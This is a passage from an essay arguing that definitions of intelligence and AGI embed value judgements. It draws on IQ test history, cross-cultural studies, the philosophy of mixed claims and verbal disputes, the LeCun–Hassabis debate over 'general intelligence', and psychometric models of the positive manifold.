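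The row about which tasks come first includes a disagreement that later models made outdated. In 2023 two AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They admitted that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, so they must have considered these less important, but they didn't explain why. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considered arithmetic and logic essential. Later models became very good at mathematics, and GPT-5 got full marks for it from Hendrycks and colleagues. The two sides could therefore have stopped arguing about arithmetic without changing their values.

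Treating a definition as only a shared vocabulary may not keep values out of it. Morris and colleagues presented DeepMind's levels as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that a scale suited to one of these purposes may not suit the others, and that designing a scale to assess risk requires deciding which risks matter. They also note that Morris and colleagues rejected Suleyman's test partly because it might encourage dangerous systems. That may be a good reason, but it goes beyond wanting a common vocabulary.

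### IQ tests and AI benchmarks

In their earlier work, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compare IQ tests with the benchmarks researchers use to rank AI models. They find that values influence both in three ways.

The choice of tasks can express values. SuperGLUE, a benchmark for language models, averaged scores on eight language tasks to measure progress towards "general-purpose" understanding. HELM, a later benchmark, used tasks that resembled socially important uses, included the detection of toxic language, and scored models on several measures besides accuracy. The HELM paper states that the choice of tasks is contestable.

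Values also affect how researchers judge whether a test is valid. Arthur Jensen held that IQ tests are valid if they help predict how well people do in some larger and more important sphere of activity, but someone has to decide which spheres are important. IQ predicts educational success, and this counts in favour of the test only because people care about education.

The third way is a feedback loop. If a school gives more teaching to children with high scores, those children will probably do better later, and their success will seem to confirm the test. In AI, a popular benchmark attracts money and effort to the kinds of model that do well on it. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, an early benchmark, involved matching sequences of words, which suits transformers, the design behind most language models. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask how much this helped transformers become dominant, but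 they don't show that different tasks would have led to different models. Whether they would have is a factual question about the history of AI, though deciding to break such a loop would depend on values.

### How the makers of IQ tests chose their questions

The history of intelligence tests is better evidence that definitions of intelligence express values than any argument about the word's meaning. Akbay describes in *Psychometric Intelligence Research* how test-makers repeatedly adjusted their questions until the scores matched what people already believed about who was bright.

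The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published their first intelligence scale in 1905. Their official task was to identify children in Paris schools who needed special classes. They wanted the scores to agree with some outside standard, such as teachers' assessments. When the scores did not match it, Binet and Simon corrected the test and gave it again. By 1911 they had removed some tests that they thought measured learning rather than intelligence, a judgement that required some idea of what intelligence is.

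The American psychologist Henry Goddard, who translated the scale, didn't believe in it at first. He changed his mind when the results agreed with the opinions of his assistants at a school for children then labelled "feeble-minded".

Lewis Terman adapted the scale for the United States and published the Stanford–Binet test in 1916. He and a colleague tested almost 2,300 children, but he based his statistics on 905, who were mostly white and middle-class, and left out those born abroad. He dropped questions that were too easy or too hard. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which Terman at first took as a finding about intelligence. By 1937 he and Maud Merrill recognised that they had needed to assume a bell curve to build the scale. Another psychologist, Quinn McNemar, observed that test-makers could get many other distributions by changing how hard the questions were.

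In 1916 girls under 14 scored slightly higher than boys on average, while boys aged 14 and over scored slightly higher than girls. When Terman and Merrill revised the test in 1937, they looked at the sexes separately and removed items that seemed unfair to one or the other. Suppose a test has 20 questions. Girls are 10 percentage points more likely than boys to answer each of 12 questions correctly, and boys have the same advantage on each of the other eight. Girls then get 0.4 more questions right on average (12 × 0.1 − 8 × 0.1). Without any change in the children's abilities, removing four of the questions that favour girls eliminates the difference, while removing the eight that favour boys instead increases the girls' lead to 1.2 questions.

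Balancing the test was reasonable, but Terman treated differences between occupations in the opposite way. In 1916 he defined "feeble-mindedness" using a score of about 68, partly because skilled professionals mostly scored above it while unskilled workers fell below it more often. So he took a gap between professionals and labourers as a sign that the test was working, and a gap between girls and boys as a sign that some of the questions were faulty. He could not have justified this difference in treatment from the scores alone. He might have had independent evidence that the sexes were equally able and that the occupations weren't, but Akbay describes his evidence about occupations as intuitive and reflecting middle-class values.

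David Wechsler objected that it was circular to validate Binet's scale by progress at school, because Binet had wanted to avoid relying on teachers' subjective opinions. According to Akbay, Wechsler later used the same kinds of evidence himself. Wechsler's adult test is one of the batteries that Johnson and colleagues used.

Measurement can reasonably start from rough judgements. The earliest instruments for measuring temperature also responded to air pressure, and physicists gradually corrected them as they came to understand heat better. Akbay argues that intelligence testers, by comparison, had no theory they could use to correct their tests. This is a harsh verdict on a century of research, though he allows that newer work on the brain might do better.

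A preference for what teachers admire can decide which questions are on a test, but it doesn't guarantee a positive manifold, so researchers still have to check whether the questions all correlate positively with one another. Suppose test-makers keep only questions that correlate with teachers' ratings at 0.5. Any two of those questions can correlate with each other at anything from −0.5 to 1. Teachers might think highly of both quick children and careful ones, for example, even if the quick ones tended to be careless.

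### What people in different cultures call intelligent

If intelligence is a thick concept, people who value different things should call different people intelligent. In *Street Smarts*, Curry (2021) reviews studies by the psychologist Robert Sternberg and others that suggest they do:

- The Chewa people of Zambia consider obedience and cooperation central to intelligence.
- The Luo people of Kenya have four terms for it, based on knowledge, respect, practical skill and initiative.
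- In the United States, white and Asian parents who emphasised success at school tended to think of intelligence as analytical ability. Latino parents who emphasised getting on with others tended to think of it as social competence.

Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko also tested children in the Kenyan village of Usenge, where more than 95% of children had parasitic illnesses. The children used herbal medicines to treat themselves and others. Their skill with these remedies did not correlate with their scores on a test of fluid intelligence, and it correlated negatively with their vocabulary scores in English, the language of their schooling. Many families placed little value on Western-style schooling, and some people refused to take studious children as apprentices.

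Curry concludes that when we call people smart, we mean that they are better than most at solving intellectual problems that we think are worth solving. On this account, a child's uncle in Usenge could say she is intelligent, a teacher from California could say she isn't, and both would be right, because each is judging her by the problems they think are worth solving.

This fits the evidence well, but it doesn't show that the uncle and the teacher disagree about values. They might agree that both medicine and English are worth knowing and just use the word for different things. And if a Chewa word covers obedience as well as cleverness, "intelligent" may be a poor translation of it. Curry would answer that people everywhere use such words to compare how well others solve problems, and that this is enough for them to be talking about the same thing. It helps to look at people's actions as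 well as their words. Parents in Usenge who encourage a promising child to leave school for an apprenticeship are acting on a view about what is worth learning. Similarly, *Conceptual schemes and human (inter)action* (Baisini, 2020) traces the dispute about measuring intelligence to contrasting ideas of success, science and education. People disagree, for example, about whether schools should select the brightest or prepare citizens.

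Values can also change the abilities themselves. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century. James Flynn, the political scientist who documented the rise, attributed it to societies coming to value solving different kinds of problems and so giving people practice in them. The children of Usenge may be another example, if those who spent more time learning about herbs spent less time on English. A community's values would then help explain a correlation between two tests, but someone with different values could still measure the same correlation.

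### Claims that are partly about values

Researchers want to know what affects intelligence, for example whether poor sleep in childhood lowers it. Alexandrova (2016), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, calls statements of this kind *mixed claims*, meaning empirical claims about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. Her examples are about well-being, such as the finding that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. To test that claim, researchers must decide whether well-being means feeling happy, being satisfied with your life, or functioning well.

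In a mixed claim, a value judgement helps to determine what researchers are measuring. Values enter science in many other ways. A government may fund research on lead poisoning because it cares about children, but the amount of lead in a child's blood doesn't depend on that concern.

This limits what they can find. Alexandrova points out that psychologists who use life-satisfaction questionnaires can never discover a person who is doing well but complains all the time. Similarly, a strictly timed intelligence test can't identify someone who is slow but brilliant. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring answered this complaint by saying that slow people have less power, like a car that has to climb a hill in low gear. He had already proposed that intelligence, as something to measure, should mean whatever the tests test. If you think care matters more than speed, you have no reason to accept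 his definition.

Alexandrova warns that researchers may fail to notice the value judgement they are making, which she calls *inattention*, or may apply a standard that the people they study have good reason to reject, which she calls *imposition*. A researcher who reported, based on an English vocabulary test, that the best young healers in Usenge were less intelligent than their classmates could be making both mistakes.

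### Using a standard without endorsing it

The philosopher Ernest Nagel argued in 1961 that scientists can judge how far something fits a standard description without approving or disapproving of it, although people call both value judgements. For example, a biologist who calls an animal anaemic judges that its blood fits the description of having too few red cells, but doesn't have to think that anaemia is bad.

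Alexandrova interprets this as advice to state mixed claims as conditionals. The AGI score from Hendrycks and colleagues would become the claim that if AGI means matching a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted abilities, then GPT-5 is 57% of the way there. You can accept the conditional even if you think the definition is absurd.

She objects that someone still has to choose the definition. Researchers could adopt the one that ordinary people use, but ordinary people disagree. They can't test every proposed definition, and choosing a few requires judging which are plausible. They could leave the choice to philosophers or the public, but questions of value come up throughout the research, and researchers often learn something about values from their results. For example, psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what growing up in institutions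 did to orphans. AI developers might likewise decide that lasting memory matters more than they had thought, after watching models without it fail at long projects.

Holroyd argues in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel* that Nagel and Alexandrova are each half right. Scientists should state their conclusions conditionally, Holroyd says, because this prevents mistakes. Suppose an economist finds that class, defined by how people describe themselves, predicts how much they save. If the economist doesn't state that definition, a colleague who defines class by occupation might wrongly rely on the result. But stating it doesn't make the research value-free, because the economist chose the definition for reasons that involve values. This seems correct, and it applies to AGI. A headline that a model is "57% of the way to AGI" leaves out the definition of AGI that the figure depends on, so readers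 will assume their own.

### Can the evidence be impartial if the definition isn't?

Some philosophers go beyond Alexandrova's point about definitions. They hold that description and evaluation are inseparable in a thick concept, so you must rely on its values whenever you test a claim that contains it. Risjord and colleagues argue against this using research on American cities.

In the late 1980s the sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton examined 20 measures of racial segregation and found that they fell into five groups, each corresponding to a different pattern. A minority may be unevenly spread across a city, rarely share neighbourhoods with the majority, occupy little space, live near the centre, or live in neighbourhoods that are next to one another. Massey and Denton called a minority *hypersegregated* if it scored at least 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, for at least four of the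 five patterns.

Values clearly influenced this definition. Living near the centre counts as a form of segregation partly because city centres had the oldest and worst housing. Massey and Denton combined the patterns because they thought several together did more harm than each would separately.

But someone who saw nothing wrong with segregation would get the same number for the index of unevenness. To calculate it, we take each neighbourhood's share of the city's Black residents and its share of the city's white residents, and find the difference, ignoring any minus sign. Then we add up the differences and halve the total. Suppose a city has two neighbourhoods. The north has 80% of the Black residents and 20% of the white ones, and the south has the rest. Both differences are 0.6, so the index is (0.6 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.6.

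In 2004 Rima Wilkes and John Iceland applied the definition to data from the 2000 census. They found that Black residents were hypersegregated in 29 metropolitan areas and Hispanic residents in two, while Asian and Native American residents were not hypersegregated in any. Risjord and colleagues examine the choice of index, the data collection and the arithmetic, and find no point at which the values in the concept might have affected these results. They add that if values had changed the results at any of these points, the results would have been less reliable.

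Their case depends on keeping the definition separate from the *indicators*, the measurements used as evidence of whether something meets it. The number 29 still depends on the cut-off of 0.6, but the cut-off is part of the definition, where anyone can see it and propose another.

Intelligence tests don't always allow this separation. If intelligence is whatever the tests test, as Boring proposed, it has no definition apart from their questions, so changing a question changes what "intelligence" means. The 1937 revision is a problem even for someone who has a separate definition. Terman and Merrill chose questions partly by whether boys and girls did equally well on them, so similar average scores for the two sexes would be poor evidence that they are equally intelligent. Here a value judgement about fairness affected a finding as well as the choice of what to study.

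To distinguish this from honest testing, Alexandrova quotes Anderson's condition that a study's design must leave a fair chance that the evidence will go against the hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues met this condition because the general factors from their test batteries could have correlated weakly, whatever values lay behind their choice of tests. A company that dropped every benchmark task its own model did badly on would not meet the condition, even with an excellent definition of intelligence.

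## The case that the dispute is about words and purposes

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human abilities are highly specialised, even though people think of themselves as general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reported the exchange as a clash over a concept that justifies billions in investment. LeCun thought that he and Hassabis disagreed largely about vocabulary.

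If he was right, the dispute was verbal, like the one between the Londoner and the New Yorker about which floor is the first. Philosophers have a way to check whether a dispute is verbal.

### Banning the word

David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts with a puzzle from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk also moves, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone who argues about this knows how the man and the squirrel moved, so only the meaning of "going round" is in dispute.

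It often isn't obvious whether a dispute is verbal, so he proposes a test:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, where settling it would help to settle the original dispute.
3. If you find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If you can't, it was probably verbal.

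Two jurors who disagree about whether a man is a murderer may still disagree about whether he held the knife, even if they stop using the word "murderer". But if two astronomers disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they may have nothing left to dispute without the word "planet", because they agree about Pluto's size and orbit.

When people argue about what something *is*, Chalmers gives each side its own term. If one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of your choices, we can call these freedom₁ and freedom₂. The philosophers may then agree about everything, or they may find they disagree about which of the two a person needs to deserve blame, and they can argue about that instead.

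The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another, so the test's result for LeCun and Hassabis won't show what divides two psychologists. The test can also fail if a language has no other words for the disagreement. If "good" were a language's only moral word, banning it would leave people unable to state their moral disagreements, though they would still have them. This is unlikely with "general intelligence", since English has plenty of other words for learning, remembering and solving problems.

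Calling a dispute verbal is a serious charge when the people involved have thought carefully about it. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* says that anyone who calls a philosophical debate verbal has a heavy burden of proof. The same caution seems right for a dispute between two people who have spent their careers on AI.

### LeCun and Hassabis without the word

To apply the test, we ban "general", "universal" and "intelligence", and give each man his own term.

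Hassabis wrote that brains and AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program. So we can call a system general₁ if it could learn anything a program can compute, given enough time, memory and data.

LeCun and three colleagues set out his side more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They stress that people have limited time, memory and attention. We can call a system general₂ if it could master any problem under limits like these.

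An invented task shows how far apart general₁ and general₂ are. The task is to learn a hidden rule that turns each set of answers to 50 yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no. There are 2⁵⁰ possible sets of answers, or about 1.1 quadrillion. If the rule follows no pattern, the only way to learn it is to memorise the result for every set. A person with unlimited paper and an unlimited lifespan could do this, which is the kind of ability general₁ requires. But at one result per second it would take about 36 million years, so nobody is general₂. With 300 questions, the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could store it either.

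This task also illustrates the *no free lunch theorem*, which both sides cite. If every possible rule is equally likely, past results are no help in predicting the next one, and no method of learning does better than guessing on average across all possible problems. A method that does well on some problems must do badly on others. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that nothing could be general in the strongest sense, and Hassabis accepts that any real system has to specialise to some degree. But most possible problems have no pattern and never come up, so the theorem doesn't settle how many of the problems people care about a single system could master.

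So brains may be general₁ even though nothing is general₂. Hassabis's claim that brains are "extremely general" and LeCun's claim that general intelligence doesn't exist could then both be true.

Their argument about chess partly disappears in the same way. LeCun says humans are terrible at chess, and his paper says even Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best player ever, is not objectively good at it. Hassabis finds it incredible what Carlsen can do with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering. If we ban "good" and "terrible", both can agree that Carlsen beats almost every person and loses to the best computers.

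Three disagreements survive the ban, though.

One question is what a brain could learn in principle. Goldfeder and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, though they think this is far from obvious. Even if it is true, it may support only part of Hassabis's claim, which is about learning, because running a program is easier than discovering it. With enough paper, you could carry out every step of a program that translates Finnish without being able to write that program or learn Finnish. An old laptop with unlimited extra memory could also run any program, and few people would call it intelligent for that reason.

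They also disagree about how well people with limited time and memory learn things that evolution did not prepare them for. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly to the kinds of task that mattered for survival but can't reach a high level at many others. Hassabis points out that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. This is a factual question, and researchers could study it by timing people as they learn different kinds of unfamiliar task. Losing to a computer at chess is weak evidence that people learn poorly, because programs that teach themselves chess play far more games than anyone could in a lifetime and may win without learning more from each game.

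Finally, they want to build different things. In a definition that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, Hassabis describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". LeCun thinks human abilities are too narrow a target. He wants systems that learn how the physical world works, use that knowledge to plan, and adapt quickly to new tasks. This difference is partly a preference and partly a forecast about which methods will work. LeCun said on the podcast that language models would not lead to human-level AI. Hassabis was closer to him on this than their exchange suggests. According to Fortune (2026), Hassabis said at Davos the following month that there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, but not from models built exactly like today's, and that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary.

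Chalmers would call this dispute partly verbal. LeCun was right that its most quotable part was about vocabulary, but the rest affects what their companies build.

### Arguing about what a word should mean

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain why people argue about how to use a word. Two cooks taste the same chili. One says that it is spicy, and the other says that it isn't. They agree about how it tastes, but if they agree to call it spicy, they will stop adding spice. Each cook is using the word in a certain way to argue that both of them should use it that way. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*.

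Their other examples have higher stakes. Callers to a sports radio show argued about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. They knew how fast he was and which races he had won, but "athlete" is a term of honour, and they disagreed about whether a horse should receive it. In a policy debate about whether waterboarding is torture, one side may follow the United Nations, which counts as torture any severe suffering inflicted to punish someone or get information. The other may follow a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain as bad as that of organ failure or death. Both sides can know what interrogators do to a prisoner, but the definition officials adopt may determine whether interrogators go on doing it.

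Much of the argument about AGI also looks like a dispute about words and purposes. In 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, an unnamed AI researcher says that some people take AGI to mean human-level test results, others take it to mean consciousness, and venture capitalists take it to mean anything that gets their company valued at $10 billion. LeCun has an interest in the word too. He co-founded AMI Labs, whose chief executive, Alexandre Lebrun, opposes using the term AGI, and the report suggests that this may help the company present itself as a "science-first" alternative. Hassabis runs a company that aims to build AGI. These interests don't make either man wrong, but they help to explain why neither would let the other decide what the word means.

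Goldfeder and colleagues say openly that they are arguing about usage. They answer the objection that their complaint is merely semantic by saying that semantics matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal. They say researchers who believe that humans are general have made copying humans the goal, and that this goal is too limited.

Plunkett and Sundell separate the topic of a dispute from the reason for having it. A couple may argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to choose a car. Two researchers may likewise argue about the word "general" because they want different projects funded. They will still disagree about funding if one of them gives up the word.

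The philosopher Teresa Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that this theory can't fully explain disagreements about values, because negotiating over a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute of that kind. Two people can define AGI identically and still disagree about whether anyone should build it. Two editors can argue about whether to print "AGI" or "human-level AI" when they care only about consistency. So even if LeCun and Hassabis were negotiating over a word, we would have to look at what each wants to do to find out whether their values differ.

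### Disputes that may never end

The philosopher W. B. Gallie proposed in 1956 that some concepts are *essentially contested*, with examples from politics, art and morality. As Aguilera Briones summarises it, competent people keep disagreeing about how to apply such a concept, and not because they are confused. The concept is thick and has several parts that people can rank differently, and new cases can change how they use it. People who use it differently also know that others dispute their use.

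Intelligence fits much of this description. If Gallie's account applies, better evidence about AI systems won't be enough to end the argument. This might not be a bad thing. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an argument that disagreement over what privacy means helps the concept adapt to new technology. Ideas about AGI have also shifted as the technology has improved. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He now thinks they lack the ability to learn from experience. Critics could call this moving the goalposts, but Vinyals may also have learned from watching the models that an ability he had taken for granted was important.

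Gallie also requires the rivals to recognise a shared example that they all trace the concept back to, and this condition is harder to meet. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether people who disagree about intelligence do so. The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis suggests that they may not, since the obvious example is the human mind, which Hassabis considers extremely general and LeCun considers specialised. Without a shared example, it is harder to show that they are contesting one concept rather than using one word for two concepts.

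### Keep the term, replace it or drop it

Chalmers recommends asking what we want X to do for us, rather than "What is X?", and then looking for whatever can do it. Philosophers call this approach *conceptual engineering*. *Education without intelligence* (Gatley, 2025) lists the options conceptual engineers consider for a defective concept: leave it alone, improve it, replace it or abandon it. People have proposed versions of all four for AGI.

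A group at the University of California, San Diego wants to keep the term "general intelligence". As Erika Johnson reported for the university, they say it doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no person has either, and it doesn't have to work like a human mind. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* adds that they don't worry about exact boundaries because we can recognise clear cases without them. People have general intelligence, for example, and a pocket calculator doesn't. This is a sensible way to use most words, and it avoids LeCun's objection that nothing can master every problem. But clear cases help least with the systems that fall between them, which are usually the ones people argue about.

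LeCun has tried two replacements. While he was at Meta he preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. His 2026 paper proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to outdo people at "anything important that we can do" and can also do useful things that we can't. LeCun and his co-authors want the field's goal to be achievable, its definition to be consistent, and progress toward it to be measurable. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unachievable, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment, and OpenAI's because testing it would require an ever-growing list of jobs. They reject the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues as inconsistent, because it calls the abilities of an educated adult general.

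The charge of inconsistency is mostly about wording. If Hendrycks and colleagues renamed their score "percentage of an educated adult's abilities", the contradiction would disappear without changing any of the numbers. Goldfeder and colleagues could still object that matching an educated adult is too modest a goal, which is a better objection because it doesn't depend on the score's name.

The three researchers who distinguished realists from pluralists about intelligence would keep "general" and drop "intelligence". Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that we don't need to suppose that a model has some inner quality called intelligence in order to measure how widely and reliably it performs. They also point out that the models with the highest scores on ARC, Chollet's set of puzzles, are not always the ones that people prefer on LMArena, a site that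 ranks models by users' preferences. This is a reason not to treat ARC as a measure of usefulness, though what people prefer isn't always what helps them either. Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its average performance over the tasks it might face, with each task weighted by how likely it is to come up:

generality = sum over all tasks of (probability of the task × performance on it)

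In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six traps that the term "AGI" makes worse. One is the *illusion of consensus*. Two investors who both say they support AGI may seem to agree when one means a machine that can do office work and the other means a machine that can make scientific discoveries. This is the reverse of a verbal dispute, because a shared word hides a real difference. Another trap is *generality debt*, in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The word "general" makes this easy because people in machine learning may mean any of the eight things the paper lists. A third is the *goal lottery*, in which a field adopts a goal with little scientific or social merit because of money or luck.

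They would rather have many specific goals, with more kinds of people helping to choose them. But they acknowledge that some supporters of AGI, including Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, have avoided the illusion of consensus by discussing the disagreements openly. So it seems possible to keep the term and avoid at least that trap.

Gatley makes a similar proposal for schools. The schools where she taught gave new pupils tests of general ability, turned the results into predicted grades, and used these as targets. She thinks that labelling children by intelligence harms them and makes education less fair, and that teachers should avoid the word "intelligence" much as they avoid "stupid". They could instead measure what each pupil can do at a particular time. She limits her argument to education, so it doesn't imply that psychologists or AI researchers should stop using the word.

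Aguilera Briones would let people keep using the term AGI but require them to fix a definition before they judge whether a system meets it. This would at least prevent a company from choosing its definition after seeing its model's results. Whoever sets the definition decides when a company can announce that it has reached AGI, and the announcement may affect the company's value or trigger regulation. Aguilera Briones therefore asks who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it later. A company that profits from a definition may still have written a good one, but a government should know about that interest before relying on the definition.

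### The tasks still have to be chosen

People who adopt a new word still have to decide which abilities to test. LeCun and his colleagues want AI to learn anything "important", but people who disagree about which tasks belong in a definition of AGI are likely to disagree about which ones are important. They say definitions based on learning come with a clear measure, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks. But someone has to choose the new tasks, because a system might adapt quickly to new board games and slowly to new kitchens.

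In the formula from Dhar and colleagues, a model's generality depends on the probabilities chosen for the tasks. Suppose one model scores 90 for summarising documents and 50 for writing code, while another scores 60 and 70. If both tasks are equally likely, the first model's generality is 70 and the second's is 65. If four requests in five are for code, the first scores 58 and the second 68. A company could base the probabilities on its users' requests, which would make them a matter of fact for that company. But it would still have chosen to measure generality by its current users' requests, and a hospital or a school might get a different ranking.

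The field would face the same decision if it dropped AGI altogether. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field needs a single goal, it could be "supporting and benefiting human beings", but people disagree at least as much about what benefits them as about intelligence. A teacher who follows Gatley's advice must still decide whether to assess essay writing, mental arithmetic or bicycle repair.

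Chalmers could reply that this is progress, because banning a word is meant to reveal what else people disagree about. If LeCun and Hassabis gave up the word "general", they could discuss directly whether a robot that can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen is worth more than a program that can design an aircraft.

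## What produces the correlations among human abilities

Suppose a school wants to select pupils by intelligence, and its governors disagree about whether to test vocabulary or pattern puzzles. If one underlying capacity drives scores on both, they can choose the test that measures it more accurately, without settling which skill is worth more. If the scores correlate for some other reason, there may be no single thing for both tests to measure, and the governors will have to decide which skill they care about. How far values enter their decision therefore depends partly on what produces the positive correlations among mental tests, which psychologists call the positive manifold. They have proposed four main explanations.

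### One cause or thousands of small ones

The simplest explanation is a *common cause*, something about people's brains or minds that varies from person to person and affects how well they do on every test. Spearman thought it might be a kind of mental energy. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) lists later candidates, including processing speed and working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook* (Deary, Cox and Ritchie, 2016) compares the idea to a cassette player. A bad player makes every tape sound worse, although some tapes are also better recorded than others. Repairing the player should therefore improve the sound of every tape, while improving the recording on one tape does nothing for the rest.

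In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, Spearman's long-standing critic, used dice to show that the same pattern of correlations could arise without a common cause. In his mature theory, which psychologists call *sampling theory*, the mind has a huge number of small components, or "bonds", which might be genes, facts, skills or habits of thought. Each test uses a random selection of bonds, and two tests correlate because they share some bonds.

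We can apply this to the four tests that illustrated Spearman's model, whose loadings on *g* were 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Suppose the mind has 10,000 components, and how good each one is in a person is unrelated to how good the others are. The vocabulary test uses 64% of them, arithmetic 49%, puzzles 36% and memory 25%. A person's score on a test is the total quality of the components it uses.

Because each test selects its components at random, about 64% of the 4,900 that arithmetic uses will also be among the 6,400 that vocabulary uses. That makes 3,136 shared components. To get the correlation, we divide by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, which is 5,600, and the answer is 0.56. The other pairs work in the same way:

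| Pair of tests | Components in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 3,136 | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 2,304 | 0.48 |
| Vocabulary and memory | 1,600 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic and puzzles | 1,764 | 0.42 |
| Arithmetic and memory | 1,225 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles and memory | 900 | 0.30 |

These are the same six correlations that Spearman's model gave, so every tetrad difference is zero here too. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) shows that, in general, the expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their shares. Each share is the square of the test's loading on *g*. In a real selection, chance would move the correlations slightly away from these averages, but with 10,000 components it would seldom move one by more than 0.01 or 0.02.

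Nothing in this example affects all four tests, yet the total quality of all 10,000 components behaves like *g*, correlating with vocabulary at 0.8, with arithmetic at 0.7, and so on. As Thomson put it, "the tests are part of *g*, not *g* part of the tests". A psychologist who had only the scores could not tell which of the two men was right. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found the two models statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

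Some defenders of *g* reply that Thomson's many components aren't so different from a general ability. The psychologist Cyril Burt wrote in 1940 that a bushel of wheat is still a bushel, even if we insist that it consists of innumerable grains. Tredoux argues that Thomson assumed what he needed to explain. In Thomson's model, any component can contribute to any test, so each is already a small piece of general ability. This is a good objection to the random version of the theory, since it isn't obvious why a component that helps with rhymes should be as likely as any other to help with puzzles. But the components could still matter in practice, because if they can change separately, a teacher might improve the ones that arithmetic uses without affecting most of the others.

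The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck had more empirical objections to sampling theory. Some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although the theory suggests that they should use few components. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards often correlate only modestly, even though the two tasks seem closely related. And brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas we would expect a more general decline if the theory were right. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that all of these findings are robust. They think sampling must be at least partly correct, because it is probably impossible to devise a test that uses only one ability.

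### Abilities that help one another grow

Han van der Maas and others proposed a third explanation in 2006, using mathematics that ecologists apply to species that benefit one another. Their explanation, *mutualism*, is that abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others develop. A large vocabulary lets a child follow more explanations and so get better at reasoning, which in turn helps the child work out what more words mean.

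In the model, an ability grows at this rate:

growth of ability *i* = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* × (sum over the other abilities of *Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ*/*Kᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the ability's current level, *aᵢ* is how fast it grows, and *Kᵢ* is the limit it would reach on its own, which depends on genes and environment. *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when the two parts add up to zero, which happens when

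*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + (sum over the other abilities of *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*)

So an adult's vocabulary equals its own limit plus a contribution from the other abilities. Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each adds a fifth of its level to the other. A child whose limits are both 50 reaches 62.5 in each. A child with a limit of 60 for vocabulary and 50 for reasoning reaches 72.9 and 64.6. The second child reasons better only because of the larger vocabulary. If the two limits vary equally across a population but are uncorrelated, the final levels correlate at 0.38.

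Much weaker help is enough if there are more abilities. If ten abilities each add 7% of their level to each of the others, every pair correlates at 0.42. The table of correlations would be the same if all ten tests instead loaded at 0.65 on a common cause. Van der Maas and colleagues report that, in general, mutualism with equal help between all abilities implies exactly the same pattern of correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

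Unlike the common-cause model, mutualism predicts that a child who is ahead in one ability will later gain more in others. It also explains why genetic differences account for more of the variation in *g* as children grow up, since the benefits of an inherited strength have had time to spread. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that correlations built up through development should be weaker in young children, whereas he finds that *g* is stable from about age three. Van der Maas and Kan dispute the premise of his argument.

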